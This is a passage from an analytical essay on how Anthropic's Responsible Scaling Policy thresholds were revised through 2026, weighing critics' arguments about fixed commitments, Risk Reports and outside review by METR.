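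Someone trying to tell learning from loosening can look for a published reason, a change log that records the old wording, and a date well before any model came near the threshold. Anthropic keeps a detailed change log, which is why outsiders can examine its revisions at all. It does less well on timing:

| Date | Revision | Reason given | How close the models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The main danger was many users with a jailbreak, not theft by a few employees | Anthropic began applying ASL-3 the same month |
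| February 2026 | A doubled pace of progress replaces the entry-level researcher | Part of a complete rewrite of the policy | Two weeks after Anthropic found a crossing hard to rule out |
| April 2026 | "Double" refers to overall progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear | Seven months before Anthropic declared the threshold met |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI | A steady trend may continue without accelerating | One week before the date at which METR thinks a crossing plausible |

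Each of the four revisions made a threshold harder to reach, made a safeguard easier to provide, or resolved an ambiguity in one of those ways. Anthropic has also tightened its policy by adding a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in March 2025, and by giving the trust the power to request outside reviews in April 2026.

The April revision mattered more than its modest description suggests, because the two readings of "double" were far apart. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace might take researchers who work four to nine times as fast. The July revision is reasonably argued but has a weakness. If AI alone kept progress steady while the supply of chips stalled, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, even though progress could jump as soon as the chips arrived.

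Honest corrections to a threshold's definition also tend to come when a model is near the threshold, because people examine a definition most closely when they have to apply it. The timing of a change therefore doesn't prove a bad motive. A developer could remove most of the suspicion about its motive by judging its next model under both the old and new definitions and publishing both results. If only the new definition lets the model pass, readers can decide whether the reason for the change is good enough.

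A policy change is harder to defend when the developer gives no reason for it. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text, though they suggest that Anthropic may have decided these dangers were unlikely to be catastrophic.

### The case against fixing thresholds far ahead

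Until 2026, Anthropic used one set of rules to describe what would make AI safe, to assess its own models and to push its staff to build safeguards. Under the 2025 version, it could deploy or store a model only if the model was far from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3 splits the three jobs into separate documents or sections. The recommendations describe what the whole industry should do. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for Anthropic, which grades its progress in public but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that assess the danger from its models.

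Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, give three main arguments for this design. The first is that the science is too immature to support precise thresholds years ahead. Anthropic's original policy required a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective computing power between each tested model and the next threshold. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be.

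Thresholds that trigger demanding safeguards also give a company a reason not to declare that a model has crossed them, and make it easier to describe an estimate of 1.97 as "less than two". Under the old policy, a model at the highest thresholds would have needed protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that in the time available without slowing down drastically, so declaring a crossing could have forced Anthropic to stop its work. He has written that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

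The last argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does, so a developer that promises to stop even if others continue may give up a great deal and achieve little. Karnofsky also doubts that pausing alone would work as a warning, since a company that paused before it could show that its model was dangerous might seem to be exaggerating.

Williams and Freund were critical of version 3 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not provide the safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, keep its promise in writing but use the exception for competitors, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because the second would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its marginal risk was small when it wasn't.

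They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A pause would have drawn public attention to the danger, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release would not. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

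In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change openly was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but his main complaint is about trust. In its first policy, Anthropic said it would pause if its models outgrew its safeguards, and employees cited this to answer critics and to justify working there. People who relied on those statements could reasonably expect more than a plan the company might revise.

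Mowshowitz also argues that public anger over broken promises gave the old policy its force. Karnofsky thinks governments are more willing to require what companies already do. If so, Mowshowitz argues, companies that promise less give lawmakers less to require. He quotes a related concern from Chris Painter of METR, who told *Time* that without a clear tripwire the danger could rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

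Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would not accept a long and costly pause, and promised to admit it publicly if he was wrong. Anthropic's November decision to pause the general release of new advanced models is an early test of that prediction, but it is too soon to know how long the pause will last or how much it will cost.

In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its highest threshold for AI research. This gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives, since he thought the old policy discouraged such declarations. But the company had other reasons to be open. It was preparing to sell shares, and companies that hide important facts from investors can be sued. Five days earlier, METR had also published a finding, reported by AP, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, so a denial would have been hard to defend.

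The declaration also required less of Anthropic than it would have in 2025, because it no longer obliged the company to stop until it had the recommended protections. A company is more willing to admit that it has crossed a threshold when doing so requires less of it, but the admission is then less useful as a protection.

### What a risk report can replace

A good Risk Report can improve on a threshold written years before because it can take account of new evidence and covers important models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic has to assess in absolute terms the risk that remains after safeguards, even when rivals' models make its own contribution look small. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions in such a structured way.

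The reports also give outside experts specific claims to dispute. Anthropic had written down its August estimate, so METR could show how close it was to two. METR reviewed the February report, found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Readers without special access have much less evidence to judge by. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, since publishing the information might speed up the race the policy is meant to make safer. But the public has to take METR's conclusion largely on trust, and METR reported that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in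 more than one way.

A report every three to six months can also be too slow. Anthropic's assessment changed from "not yet" in August to "met" in November. But the policy requires an extra analysis within 30 days if the company finds that an internal model poses significantly more risk than any it has publicly analysed, which shortens the gap between reports.

The biggest difference is that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The report then explains their decision rather than determining it. Mowshowitz complains that the August report concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions. The trust could have asked for an outside review of that report but had not done so when he wrote.

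Even the policy's strictest requirement for outside review has a gap, because it applies only once a model crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of future models, while maintaining that Mythos 5.2 had not met it. The company could therefore argue that it has passed its highest threshold but has no model that triggers the review. METR's work shows that Anthropic accepts outside review voluntarily, but a company that wanted to avoid review could make this argument.

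Risk Reports can therefore replace much of the detail in a threshold, such as which tests to use and how to interpret their results, but they can't replace a consequence fixed in advance. That consequence could be milder than a complete halt. Williams and Freund suggest board approval, which would burden a company little and so give it little reason to deny that it had crossed the threshold. A developer could require that approval and an outside review as soon as it could no longer rule out a crossing, and reserve a pause for stronger evidence of danger.
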